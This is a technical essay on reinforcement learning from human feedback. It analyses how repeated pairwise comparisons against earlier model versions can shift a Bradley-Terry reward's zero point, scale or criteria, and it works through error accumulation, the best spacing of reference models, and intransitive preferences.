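# Does judging each AI model against its predecessor make the learned reward drift?

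## How comparisons become a reward, and what could drift

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's choices between answers. Developers show a judge two answers to the same question and record which one the judge prefers. They use many such choices to fit a reward model, a network that scores any answer, and then train the AI model to write answers that score highly. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) write that the method is appealing because qualities such as tone, politeness or creativity have no single correct answer for a model to imitate, and because people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

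Developers usually repeat this process. They collect new comparisons on the improved model's answers, refit the reward model and train again. The answers being judged therefore get better from round to round, and in many set-ups so does the reference answer they are compared with. The question is whether, as the reference changes, a score of 2 in the tenth round still means the same thing as in the first.

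### One round of training

A round begins with prompts, which are questions or requests. Developers have usually already trained the model on example answers written by people, and it now produces two or more answers to each prompt. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a public collection of human feedback, in which the prompt was a question about who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the judge preferred that answer. The training data keep the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one, but no score for how good either answer was. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the preferred answer only has to be better than the alternative and need not be correct.

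Judges can be contractors, ordinary users or other AI models. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic had contractors chat with a model and pick the better of two replies at every turn. The contractors could also mark how strongly they preferred it. The researchers dropped the weakest preferences and counted all the others equally, so the size of a score difference reflects how often judges agree, not how strong their preferences are.

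Next comes the reward model. Developers typically take a language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the network until preferred answers tend to get higher numbers than rejected ones. They then train the AI model on those numbers: it writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A penalty holds the model near its starting point, since a model under strong pressure can find answers that the reward model overrates. (Papers often call that starting point the "reference model". It is a separate thing from the reference in a comparison, although sometimes the same model fills both roles.)

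Bai and colleagues repeated this loop roughly once a week for about five weeks and collected 22,000 comparisons. Their reward models had become unreliable at high scores, where there were few examples to learn from, so the team used its best AI model so far to produce more. Each time, they mixed the new comparisons with the old ones and trained a new reward model and a new AI model.

Developers now routinely repeat this process. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF in production as continual updating of both the preference data and the reward models. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) report 15 versions of a social chat model at Meta between January 2024 and September 2025, with each cycle drawing on conversations with the previous version. Companies that buy comparisons from outside also receive them in batches, which Lambert says typically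 arrive weekly over about six weeks.

### From win rates to scores

The step from choices to scores nearly always rests on the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose answer A has score a and answer B has score b. The model assumes that

P(judge prefers A to B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)).

If answers a and b have equal scores, each has an even chance of being chosen. As a's score rises above b's, the chance that a is chosen rises along an S-shaped curve. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Ernst Zermelo published the formula in 1928 in work on chess, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, according to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023).

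Written in terms of odds, the formula becomes simpler still. If p is the chance that A wins, then

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b.

The left-hand side is the log-odds of a win. Elo ratings, used in chess, measure the same quantity in smaller units, with a 400-point lead meaning odds of ten to one. One unit of log-odds is therefore 400 / ln 10, or about 174 Elo points. Bai and colleagues use this figure to convert between reward scores and their models' win rates.

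Take a new model whose answers win 55% of the time. The odds are 0.55 to 0.45, or 1.22 to one. The natural logarithm of 1.22 is 0.20, and 0.20 times 174 is 35 Elo points. (The official table of the International Chess Federation, FIDE (2023), has 36 points for a 55% score, because it uses a slightly different curve.)

| Win rate | Log-odds | Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 35 |
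| 60% | 0.41 | 70 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 191 |
| 91% | 2.30 | 400 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 798 |

Only the difference a − b appears in the formula. Adding 5 to every score therefore changes no prediction, so no number of comparisons can show where zero lies. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, note that even adding a different constant for each prompt fits the data equally well. Someone has to choose the zero, for example by fixing one model's score or setting the average to zero. The unit, by contrast, comes from the data and depends on how reliably the judges pick the better answer.

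### Which answers meet in a comparison

In practice, developers sample the two answers for each comparison in one of three ways, and the choice determines what they can learn from the comparisons about progress between rounds.

The simplest design draws both answers from the current model. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) presents this as the standard loop: fit the reward, update the model, have people judge pairs of the updated model's answers, and add their judgments to the data. That is enough to teach a model which of its own answers people like best. But judges never compare answers from different versions of the model, so the rounds are linked only indirectly, if at all, through the reward model, which has to place answers from all rounds on one scale by what they have in common. The design can also waste comparisons. Li and Yan analyse an algorithm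 of this type, called VPO, in a toy case with one good answer and two equally bad ones. With a probability of at least 16%, the model performs badly for an exponentially long time, because it keeps producing the two bad answers for comparison and almost never produces the good one.

Another option is to compare the new model with its predecessor. Li and Yan's algorithm does this by drawing one answer from the previous version and one from the current version. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, use no judge. They refit the reward model on pairs of answers from the updated and previous models, and count the newer answer as better on the grounds that training has just improved the model. They discard pairs where the old reward model clearly scores the newer answer lower. When each version is compared only with the one before it, comparing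 version 3 with version 1 means adding the result for 3 against 2 to the result for 2 against 1, and the errors add up as well.

Developers can instead compare every version with the same opponent. The algorithm in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) pairs each answer from the current model with one from the original, unchanged model. Two versions that never met can then be compared through their results against the original. But a fixed opponent falls behind as the model improves, and lopsided comparisons are less informative. Under Bradley-Terry, the information that one comparison gives about a score difference is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the win rate. That product is 0.25 for an even match and about 0.01 at a 99% win rate, so the lopsided comparison gives about one twenty-fifth as much information.

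Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, tested how much this matters. They trained one model on pairs of responses from its latest version, and another on pairs that set the latest version against the initial model. After three iterations, the two beat the initial model 91.24% and 89.44% of the time, respectively. The direction fits the theory, but the gap is small, perhaps because a comparison at a 90% win rate still carries about a third of the information of an even one. Their own algorithm is a compromise that keeps the opponent fixed for a stretch of training and then replaces it with the model that stretch produced, so the opponent changes less often and each change spans more training.

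Training programmes often mix these designs. In Bai and colleagues' work at Anthropic, the two replies could come from the same model or from different ones, and in the last phase the researchers often had several versions in use at once. But they measured progress in Elo from a fixed point, the model before RLHF. Meta's team compared successive versions side by side with their predecessors before launch, to check whether the product was improving. The pairs used to train a reward can differ from those used to measure progress, and drift in one set may not show up in the other.

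### Level, scale and criterion

"Drift" can mean several things here. In a simple example, version 1 of a model makes 30 factual errors per hundred answers, version 2 makes 20, and version 3 makes 10 but also writes longer answers. Judges who care only about accuracy prefer version 2 to version 1 in 55% of comparisons, and version 3 to version 2 in 55%. With version 1 set at 0, version 2 scores 0.20 and version 3 scores 0.40, and there is no drift yet.

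Level drift is a change in the zero point. Suppose the developers refit the reward model after the second round, and the new fit puts version 2 at zero and version 3 at 0.20. The differences between versions are still correct, but a chart of raw scores would hide the progress, because version 3 would appear at 0.20, where version 2 stood a round earlier. A rule such as "accept only answers that score above 0.10" would become stricter without anyone changing it. Level drift does not affect the training step. In the formula that Li and Yan use, the ideal model gives each answer a probability proportional to its probability under the starting model times e^(score/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt multiplies every term by the same number, which cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to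 one.

Scale drift is a change in how much quality one unit of score represents. If half the judges in the second round are in a hurry and pick at random, version 3 beats version 2 in only 52.5% of comparisons, which is 0.10 in log-odds. Making ten fewer errors added 0.20 to the score in the first round but adds only 0.10 in the second. More careful judges would have the opposite effect. This kind of drift does affect training, because halving every score in e^(score/β) has the same effect as doubling β. Unless the developers rescale the scores, training changes the model less than it would have on the old scale.

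Criterion drift is a change in the qualities that raise an answer's score. By the second round, errors have become rarer, so the judges start to favour the answer that looks more thorough. Version 3 still wins 55% of the time, but now because its answers are longer. The scores are 0, 0.20 and 0.40, the same as they were without drift. The change can't be seen in the win rates, and the next model will learn to write longer answers.

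Researchers have directly observed criteria shifting in a related task. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched developers write criteria for grading language model output and found that they kept revising the criteria as they read more of it. The researchers called this "criteria drift" and compared it to teachers adjusting a marking scheme as common mistakes turn up. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents a scoring tool built on the same premise. However, this work concerns people writing grading rules, not choosing between pairs of answers. Criteria can also change on purpose. Nie and colleagues revised the questions they asked annotators as the product gained new features and faults, and kept only two core questions throughout.

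Psychologists long ago drew much the same distinctions for questionnaires given to different groups of people. *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method*, a study of a depression questionnaire, describes the usual order of tests. Researchers first check whether the items measure the same thing in each group, because otherwise the scores cannot be compared at all. If the items pass, researchers check whether a unit means the same in each group and, last, whether the starting level does. *Measurement invariance of the kidney disease and quality of life instrument (KDQOL-SF)*, which compares veterans with other patients, tests the level only for items that have already passed the unit test. The same order makes sense for rewards, since correcting the zero point does little good if the score has come to measure something else.

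Real data seldom show which kind of change has occurred. When Bai and colleagues repeated an earlier measurement, the Elo gaps between their models were smaller than before. They attributed this mainly to a change in how the models generated text, but said that the pool of contractors might also have changed, or that contractors who had grown used to better models might have come to expect more.

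Two older kinds of evidence can help distinguish these explanations. Chess federations have applied nearly the same formula for decades to players whose opponents kept changing, so their records show what happens to a rating scale when no permanent player serves as a reference point. Experiments on human judgment are relevant to the formula's one assumption, that a judge who has just read ten excellent answers will treat the eleventh as she would have after ten poor ones.

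## What a chain of comparisons determines when judges are consistent

If judges keep to one standard, the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly in every round. Any remaining drift then comes from chance or from the choice of which answers to compare.

### Differences between connected items

In the earlier example of three versions, judges preferred each new version to the last in 55% of comparisons. That put version 3 at 0.40 log-odds above version 1, although no judge had compared the two. Bradley-Terry predicts that judges who did compare them would prefer version 3 about 60% of the time.

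This works because a path of comparisons leads from version 1 to version 3. If judges only compare answers from the same version, the rewards for each version have their own arbitrary zero. Bong and Rinaldo (2022) point out in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* that no amount of data can rank two items from groups that judges never compare. With ten rounds and no comparisons between them, choosing a zero for one round still leaves nine unknown offsets.

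Even a connected set of comparisons can fail to give finite scores. Lester Ford showed in 1957 that the best-fitting scores are finite and unique only if, however the items are split into two groups, each group contains an item that has beaten one in the other group. If version 3 wins all 400 of its comparisons with version 2, the fit puts version 3 infinitely far ahead. The developers can conclude only that the gap is large, probably more than 4.9 log-odds (the 95% lower limit).

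The unit of the scores is also a convention. The model in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) divides the score difference by σ, a measure of how noisy the judgments are. Doubling both σ and all the scores leaves every win rate unchanged. The comparisons therefore measure quality in units of judges' noise, and the unit stays the same between rounds only if the noise stays the same.

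Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, show how hard it is to separate the judges' ability from the differences between answers. They assume that the scores of a model's answers to a prompt follow a bell curve, and calculate how often judges pick the better of two answers. In one case, they do so 78% of the time. Halving either the judges' ability to tell answers apart or the spread of the answers' scores lowers this to 67%. A model whose answers have become more alike would therefore produce noisier labels even if the judges were perfectly consistent.

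### What links the rounds in a reward model

So far the items have been versions of a model, which judges can compare many times, as in public chatbot rankings. Sun and colleagues cite a ranking of 130 models with over 1.7 million comparisons, in which each model took part in more than 26,000 on average. A reward model, however, has to score individual answers, and a typical answer appears in only one comparison. In the comparison data alone, nearly every answer therefore belongs to an isolated pair. A data set with N answers then has N/2 comparisons, but estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of N log N.

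Shared features connect these pairs. The network turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and learns one function from embeddings to scores. Sun and colleagues compare this to sports analysts rating a new team from its line-up and budget before it has played. In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum of features, fitted by ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. If one fewer error raises the score by 0.3 in the first round's pairs, it raises the score by the same amount in the tenth round's.

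The link between rounds covers only the features that vary within the comparisons. Suppose a score depends on errors and on whether the answer has headings. No first-round answer has headings, every second-round answer does, and judges compare answers only within a round. Both rounds then help determine the weight on errors, but they give no evidence about the weight on headings, because the two answers in a pair never differ in that respect. The offset between the rounds includes the weight on headings, so the offset is unknown too. The network will still produce a number for the offset, but that number will depend on the network's starting weights and training settings. A modest number of comparisons between answers with and without headings would be enough to determine the offset.

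Sun and colleagues prove that if the true reward is a sufficiently smooth function of the embedding, then with enough comparisons a neural reward model converges to it, up to an additive constant, over a large part of the embedding space. But a newly trained model may write answers unlike those in the labelled data, and when the process is repeated, the newest answers are the most likely to differ. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, points out that a reward model's scores away from the labelled data are learned and not observed.

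The size of score differences also depends on this kind of generalisation. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, observe that standard training can infer the strength of a preference only by generalising between comparisons. The network learns a large gap if pairs with similar differences nearly always go the same way, and a small one if they split evenly. Their method also uses a clue such as the judge's response time, since people tend to decide faster when their preference is stronger. In simulations, it matched an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit using 61–83% as much data. So when rounds have few features in common, the unit of the score scale may be as uncertain as its zero point, even though no judge has changed.

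### Which changes affect training

Whether these uncertainties matter depends on how developers use the scores. When they train with a penalty, the ideal model described earlier gives an answer y to a prompt x the probability

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where π₀ is the starting model, r is the reward, β is the strength of the penalty and Z(x) makes the probabilities for that prompt sum to one. As before, a constant added to all the scores for a prompt cancels, even if it differs from prompt to prompt. The comparisons can't determine it, and training doesn't need it.

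A change of scale, by contrast, does affect the trained model. Suppose that a model can give only two answers, which are equally likely before training, that the better one scores 1 point more, and that β is 0.5. Training makes the better answer e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the other, so it appears 88% of the time. If the same difference in quality adds only half a point to the score, the better answer is 2.7 times as likely and appears 73% of the time. Keeping the 1-point difference and raising β to 1 would have the same effect.

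If each round starts from the model that the previous round produced, the exponents add up, and after three rounds the model is proportional to π₀ · e^((r₁ + r₂ + r₃)/β). Any constants still cancel, but differences in scale don't average out over the rounds. A round with a stretched scale contributes more to the final model than one with a compressed scale.

The constant cancels only if it applies to every answer the model could give to the prompt. In the example with headings, the unknown offset looks like a difference in level between two rounds, but a model that can answer the same prompt with or without headings would receive the offset only when it used them. If the network happened to set the offset at +1, then with β at 0.5 training would multiply the odds of using headings by 7.4, with no basis in the judgments. Apparent level drift between rounds can therefore become criterion drift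 within a prompt.

Some uses of a reward model need less information than penalised training, and others need more:

| Use of the scores | Same constant added to all answers to a prompt | All scores multiplied by the same positive number |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the best of several answers to one prompt | No effect | No effect |
| Training with a penalty | No effect | Same as changing β |
| Keeping answers above a fixed score | Changes which answers pass | Changes which answers pass, unless the threshold is zero |
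| Charting the average score over time | Creates a false rise or fall | Stretches or shrinks real gains |

Picking the best answer requires only that the answers be ranked correctly. Sun and colleagues base an alternative training method on this, using a simple classifier that aims to rank answers correctly without having to predict the judges' exact win rates. Thresholds and progress charts require more, because they depend on the zero point of the scores. If newer prompts happen to have higher constants, the average score can rise even when neither the model nor the reward model has changed. The same problem affects comparisons of two reward models. A raw score of 2 from one and 1.5 from the other does not show that the first rates the answer more highly, and a cautious developer who always takes the lower score may in effect be using only one of them.

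### How errors add up along a chain

Chance errors remain even when the comparisons determine everything in principle. Suppose that judges make n independent comparisons between two neighbouring versions, and that the newer one's true win rate is p. The observed win rate has variance p(1 − p)/n. Close to p, a small change in the win rate changes the log-odds by 1/(p(1 − p)) times as much. Multiplying the variance by the square of that factor gives the variance of the estimated score difference:

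variance of one link ≈ 1 / (n p(1 − p)).

With 400 comparisons at a 55% win rate, the variance is 1/99, and the standard error is its square root, 0.10. The estimated improvement is 0.20, so the 95% interval runs from about 0 to 0.40, and 400 comparisons are barely enough to show that the new version is better.

If each link uses fresh comparisons, the errors are independent and their variances add. After 100 links the variance is about 1, so the standard error is about 1 log-odds, or 174 Elo points. The true distance is about 20 log-odds, and the estimate will usually fall between 18 and 22. The standard error has fallen from 50% of the distance on one link to 5% on a hundred. Such a chain is quite good evidence that there was a great deal of progress overall, but poor evidence of which rounds helped.

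The accumulated error behaves like a random walk. Each link is as likely to add an overestimate as an underestimate, so the chain wanders away from the truth without a preferred direction, and the typical error grows with the square root of the number of links. (A rule that promotes only versions that win a test is different, because it favours lucky results and so adds a bias.)

Converting win rates to log-odds also introduces a small bias. In the chain above, it is about 0.05 after 100 links, compared with a standard error of 1. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, work out a case where the bias matters more. Two items are never compared directly, but each is compared L times with every opponent in the same large set. Adding opponents shrinks the random error in the estimated gap between the two items but leaves a bias of 3/(4L), which falls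 only with more comparisons per opponent. With L at 100, the bias is 0.0075, too small to worry most developers. But thousands of links with few comparisons each could still leave an error that adding links would not remove.

### How far apart the references should be

Developers can choose how often to replace the reference. Suppose a model has improved by 4 log-odds in total and the budget covers 8,000 comparisons to measure the improvement. The table gives the standard error for four designs with equal steps. The last column drops the assumption of perfect judges and shows how far the estimate would fall short if they picked at random in 2% of comparisons. All the figures are calculated from the formulas above, not taken from published results.

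| Number of links | Win rate in each link | Comparisons per link | Standard error of the total | Shortfall with 2% random choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 55% | 400 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 73% | 2,000 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 88% | 4,000 | 0.069 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 98% | 8,000 | 0.084 | 0.44 |

A chain of twenty small steps is far less precise than a chain of two large ones and would need about 340,000 comparisons to match it. Comparing the first and last versions directly is also slightly less precise than using two links, because the older version wins so rarely that most judgments add little information.

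The best spacing follows from a short derivation. Call the total gap D, the number of comparisons N and the gap in each link g. The chain has D/g links, and each gets Ng/D comparisons. Multiplying the number of links by the variance of one link gives

total variance = D² / (N g² p(1 − p)).

Only g² p(1 − p) depends on the spacing, so the best design makes it as large as possible. A wider gap increases g² because the chain needs fewer links, but it reduces p(1 − p) because each comparison becomes more one-sided. Under Bradley-Terry, p(1 − p) equals 1/(4 cosh²(g/2)), where cosh is the hyperbolic cosine. Setting the derivative to zero gives

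g tanh(g/2) = 2,

and hence g ≈ 2.4. That is a win rate of about 92%, or 417 Elo points. The optimum is fairly flat, and any gap between 1.5 and 3.5 log-odds (win rates from 82% to 97%) gives a standard error within about 15% of the best.

For a model that gains 0.20 per round, the best reference would be the version from twelve rounds earlier. In the chain of 100 links, the developers made 40,000 comparisons and got a standard error of 1.0. If they had used the same number of comparisons to compare every tenth version with the one ten rounds before it, the standard error would have been 0.15.

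The 92% figure assumes the Bradley-Terry curve is right at high win rates, where a few careless clicks make a large difference. If 2% of choices are random, the direct comparison is off by 0.44, five times its standard error, and four links become slightly better than two when both bias and sampling error are counted. So somewhat closer spacing looks safer in practice.

The figure is also about measuring total progress, which is a different task from training a reward model. Sun and colleagues advise comparing answers that are fairly close in reward, since their error bound for a single score difference contains 1/(p(1 − p)) and grows without limit as p approaches 1. This is consistent with the figure because evenly matched comparisons give the most precise estimate of one small gap, but measuring a large gap with them takes too many links.

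### Comparison designs beyond the chain

Statisticians have studied the same trade-off for arbitrary sets of comparisons, using an analogy with electrical circuits. Each item is a junction, and each compared pair is a resistor whose resistance equals the variance of that link. *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality* (Chen, 2023) gives two rules for combining them. Resistances in series add, as the variances in a chain do. For parallel routes, the conductances (one divided by the resistance) add, so a second route always lowers the variance. If the path from version 1 through version 2 to version 3 has a variance of 0.02, and a direct comparison of 1 with 3 also has a variance of 0.02, the combined estimate has a variance of 0.01.

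The resistance between two junctions, taking every route into account, is called the effective resistance. It is also the Cramér-Rao bound for the score difference, so no unbiased method can have a smaller variance. Chen shows that with enough comparisons the standard fit comes close to this limit. Han and colleagues extended the result to very uneven designs in October 2026. Their error bound for any pair has one term that grows with the square root of the effective resistance between the two items, and another that depends on how well connected the whole design is. Long chains are so poorly connected that they meet the theorem's conditions only with very many comparisons per link. But the theorem is unnecessary for a simple chain, because the best fit just adds up the links' log-odds.

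Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama work out what this means for standard designs when every compared pair gets the same number of judgments (*Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, 2019). On a line of n items, their bound on the relative error grows with √n, whereas earlier theory allowed it to grow with n². For a star, in which every item is compared with one central item, the bound does not grow with n, apart from logarithmic factors. They prove that no method can do much better than these bounds.

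Shah and colleagues fix the total number of comparisons instead, which makes the chain look even worse, since a longer chain has fewer judgments per link. For d items and n comparisons, the squared error summed over all items scales as d²/n for a star or for a design that compares every pair. For a chain, it scales between d³/n and d⁴/n. To test this ranking of designs, they had paid online workers judge the areas of circles, people's ages from photographs and the distances between cities. For each task, they randomly assigned 140 workers to one of five designs. Comparing every pair generally gave the smallest errors and the chain the largest. They did not test the star on workers, although it did well in their simulations.

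These results seem to favour comparing every version with a permanent reference, in a star design, as long as all scores stay within a fixed range, which Shah and colleagues assume. If 101 versions were almost equally good, and 400 comparisons linked the central one to each of the other 100, the standard error of the score difference between any two of those 100 would be about 0.14. For the two ends of a chain with the same total number of comparisons, it would be 1.0. But a model that keeps improving leaves the fixed range. After 100 rounds that each raised the score by 0.20, the newest version would lose to the first about once in 485 million comparisons. With the first version at the centre, comparisons with early versions would still be informative, but those with the latest ones would give the developers almost no information.

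Bong and Rinaldo drop the assumption of a fixed range. In their analysis, each comparison counts in proportion to p(1 − p), and the result depends on the gap between items that judges actually compare rather than the distance from best to worst. Their example is a banded design, where items stand at equal intervals and judges compare only those within a certain number of places of each other. As the list grows and its range widens, the largest compared gap stays roughly constant. Their theory then requires far fewer repeats of each comparison than the earlier bound did. In simulations with 100 items, the actual errors followed their bound much more closely as the range widened.

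Chen finds that if each item is compared with neighbours up to about √n places away, the gap between distant items is nearly as easy to estimate as the gap between close ones. For 100 versions, that means ten places. Chen's formula suggests that, for a fixed total number of judgments, widening this band of comparisons from one place to ten cuts the error for distant pairs by a factor of about seven, provided that the win rates don't become too lopsided. If each round gains 0.20 log-odds, versions ten places apart differ by 2 log-odds, which is close to the best spacing for a chain. The band would also keep some direct evidence about each round, which a chain of every tenth version would not.

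Extra links also make it possible to check whether preferences add up. If judges are consistent, the direct result for version 3 against version 1 should agree with the sum of the results for 2 against 1 and 3 against 2, apart from chance. At 400 comparisons per link, the standard error of the difference between the direct result and the sum is about 0.17, so the check would reliably catch only fairly large disagreements. A pure chain doesn't allow this check because it has only one route between any two versions.

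## What the chain hides when preferences do not add up

In the earlier example of three versions, Bradley-Terry predicted that judges would prefer version 3 to version 1 in 60% of comparisons. Real judges might do so in 52% or 70%, or might even prefer version 1. A chain gives the same scores in all these cases, because nobody compares version 3 with version 1.

### Preferences can be ordered without adding up

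Preferences are transitive if judges who usually prefer A to B, and B to C, also usually prefer A to C. Bradley-Terry also requires the log-odds of preferring A to C to equal the sum of the log-odds for A over B and B over C. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, prove that Elo scores misrepresent even some simple games in which the players have a clear order. Games with several strategies can depart further from Bradley-Terry. Lee and Chen (2025), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, modelled professional matches of the video game StarCraft II. Under Bradley-Terry, if one player ranks above another, every third player should find the higher-ranked one at least as hard to beat. In their best predictive model, over 70% of player triplets broke this rule.

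AI judges' preferences also fail to add up, but by less. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had GPT-4-Turbo compare the answers of 20 models. GPT-4-Turbo's own answers tied with GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o's beat Claude 3 Opus's 68% of the time. If the preferences added up, GPT-4-Turbo's answers would also have beaten Claude 3 Opus's 68% of the time, but they won 72%. The discrepancy is 0.19 in log-odds, about as large as one round's progress in the earlier examples.

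The researchers found no cycles in the overall win rates. But when they ranked the models by results against one opponent, using each of the 20 models in turn as that opponent, only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. On single instructions, the judge's preferences were intransitive in about 4% of cases when the three models differed clearly in strength, and in 8.5% when they were similar. Successive versions of one model are usually similar, so the higher figure is probably more relevant. A weaker judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, was intransitive in 21–23% of cases, largely because it favoured answers by their position in the prompt. Both judges are now old, but *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) reviews recent work and also finds that intransitivity is common and worse in weaker judges.

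Win rates can fail to add up even when the judges are perfectly consistent. Suppose Bradley-Terry holds exactly on every prompt, and half the prompts are about coding and half about writing. Version 2 improves coding by 2 log-odds, and version 3 improves writing by 2. Each new version then wins 88% of comparisons with the last on one half of the prompts and 50% on the other, or 69% overall. Chaining these two results predicts that version 3 will beat version 1 in 83% of comparisons, but it would actually win 88%, because it is 2 log-odds ahead on every prompt. If both improvements had been in coding, each version would still beat the last in 69% of comparisons, but version 3 would beat version 1 in only 74%.

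### Attention that varies between pairs

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, studies another cause, which is that judges have limited time and notice some differences more easily than others. In Xing's model, the log-odds of preferring one answer to another are

log-odds = d + s × (difference in value).

Here "value" means what the judge would conclude after considering everything relevant. The sensitivity s measures how well the judge detects a difference in value, and d is any pull towards one answer that comes from something else, such as its format or its position on the screen. A 50% win rate can therefore mean that two answers are equally good, or that one contains a serious error that judges rarely notice. Bradley-Terry treats both cases as a difference of zero.

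If s is the same for every pair and d is zero, all the scores are multiplied by s and Bradley-Terry still holds. If s varies between pairs, there may be no set of scores that matches the judges' choices. Xing gives an example with three items, which can stand for successive versions C, B and A, with C the oldest. Their true values are 0, 1 and 2. Judges easily see why B is better than C, but A's advantages are harder to spot. For a small number e, the log-odds are:

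- 5e for B over C
- e for A over B
- e for A over C

When e is 0.2, judges prefer B to C 73% of the time and prefer A to each of the others 55% of the time, so the majority is right about every pair.

A chain adds 5e and e, which puts A ahead of C by 6e, six times the lead found by comparing them directly. This implies that A will beat C 77% of the time, but the actual figure is 55%.

Fitting all three pairs, with equal numbers of comparisons, causes a different problem. At the best fit, each version's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. For small log-odds, the win rate is about 1/2 plus a quarter of the log-odds, so this condition becomes a pair of simple equations. With C's score set at 0 and a and b as the scores of A and B,

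(a − b) + a = e + e, from A's results, and

(b − a) + b = −e + 5e, from B's results.

The solution is a = 8e/3 and b = 10e/3. The fit ranks B above A because B's large win over C raises its score so much, even though judges who compare A and B directly prefer A. Solving the full equations without the approximation at e = 0.2 also ranks B above A, with scores of 0.63 for B and 0.52 for A.

Replacing Bradley-Terry with a simpler score doesn't help either. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani et al., 2026) discusses alternatives such as a model's average win rate, which remains meaningful when preferences contain cycles. In this example, B's average win rate is 59% and A's is 55%, so B still comes first. The chain gets the order right, but it makes the step from C to B five times as large as the step from B to A, even though the two steps are equal in value.

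### The fitted reward depends on which pairs judges compare

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that, whether or not Bradley-Terry is true, the standard fit minimizes the average gap between the judges' actual win rates and the win rates that the scores predict. The gap for each pair of answers is measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probabilities, and weighted by how often the pair appears in the data. If Bradley-Terry is true, the gap can be zero for every pair, and the weights don't matter once there are enough comparisons. If it is false, no set of scores can match every win rate, and the fit favors accuracy on the pairs that judges compare most often.

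More data does not remove the error that comes from fitting Bradley-Terry to preferences that do not follow it. Pukdee and colleagues trained networks on two sets of artificial preferences, one that followed Bradley-Terry and one that did not. They built both sets to have the same best Bradley-Terry approximation. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores came close to that approximation for both sets, but the average error in the predicted win rates was 2.8 percentage points for the set that followed Bradley-Terry and 6.6 for the set that did not.

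The three versions show how much the weights can matter. The two links add up to 5e more than the direct result, and the fit spreads this discrepancy over the three pairs in inverse proportion to how often judges compare each one. The table, calculated from Xing's approximation, varies only how often judges compare A with C.

| Comparisons of A with C, relative to each neighbouring pair | Score of A | Score of B | Ranked first |
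|---|---|---|---|
| None (a chain) | 6e | 5e | A |
| One tenth as many | 5.2e | 4.6e | A |
| Equally many | 2.7e | 3.3e | B |
| Ten times as many | 1.2e | 2.6e | B |

B overtakes A once judges compare A with C more than a third as often as they compare each neighbouring pair, even though the judges' preferences are the same in every row.

Replacing the reference model each round also changes which pairs judges compare. When preferences don't fit Bradley-Terry, the learned reward can therefore change from round to round even if every judge's verdict on each pair stays the same. Comparing every pair equally often doesn't fully solve this. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, note that this balanced design isolates the part of judges' preferences that behaves like score differences when judges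 give graded scores. That isn't guaranteed when judges record only wins and losses, because win rates don't change in a straight line with score differences.

### Why a chain always fits perfectly

Xing proves that a set of scores can reproduce the observed log-odds exactly if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. The log-odds from C to B, B to A and A back to C sum to 5e + e − e = 5e, so no scores can fit the three versions exactly. In a connected design, the number of independent loops is the number of compared pairs, minus the number of items, plus one. A chain of 21 versions has 20 compared pairs, so it has 20 − 21 + 1 = 0 independent loops.

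A chain has no loops, so some set of scores fits it perfectly whatever the win rates are, even if the judges tossed coins. Luo and Liu (2026), in *Likelihood-Free Significant Rankability Test through Hodge Projection*, propose a test of whether comparisons contain more of a ranking than chance would produce. They note that the test cannot distinguish a ranking from chance when scores can fit every possible set of results, as they can for a chain.

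Developers can test whether preferences add up by also comparing a model with the one two versions earlier, which closes a loop. In Xing's example with e at 0.2, the discrepancy is 1.0. With 400 comparisons of each pair, its standard error is about 0.18, so developers would be very unlikely to miss it. Detecting a smaller discrepancy of 0.19, as in Xu and colleagues' example, with 80% probability would take about 3,000 human comparisons of each pair.

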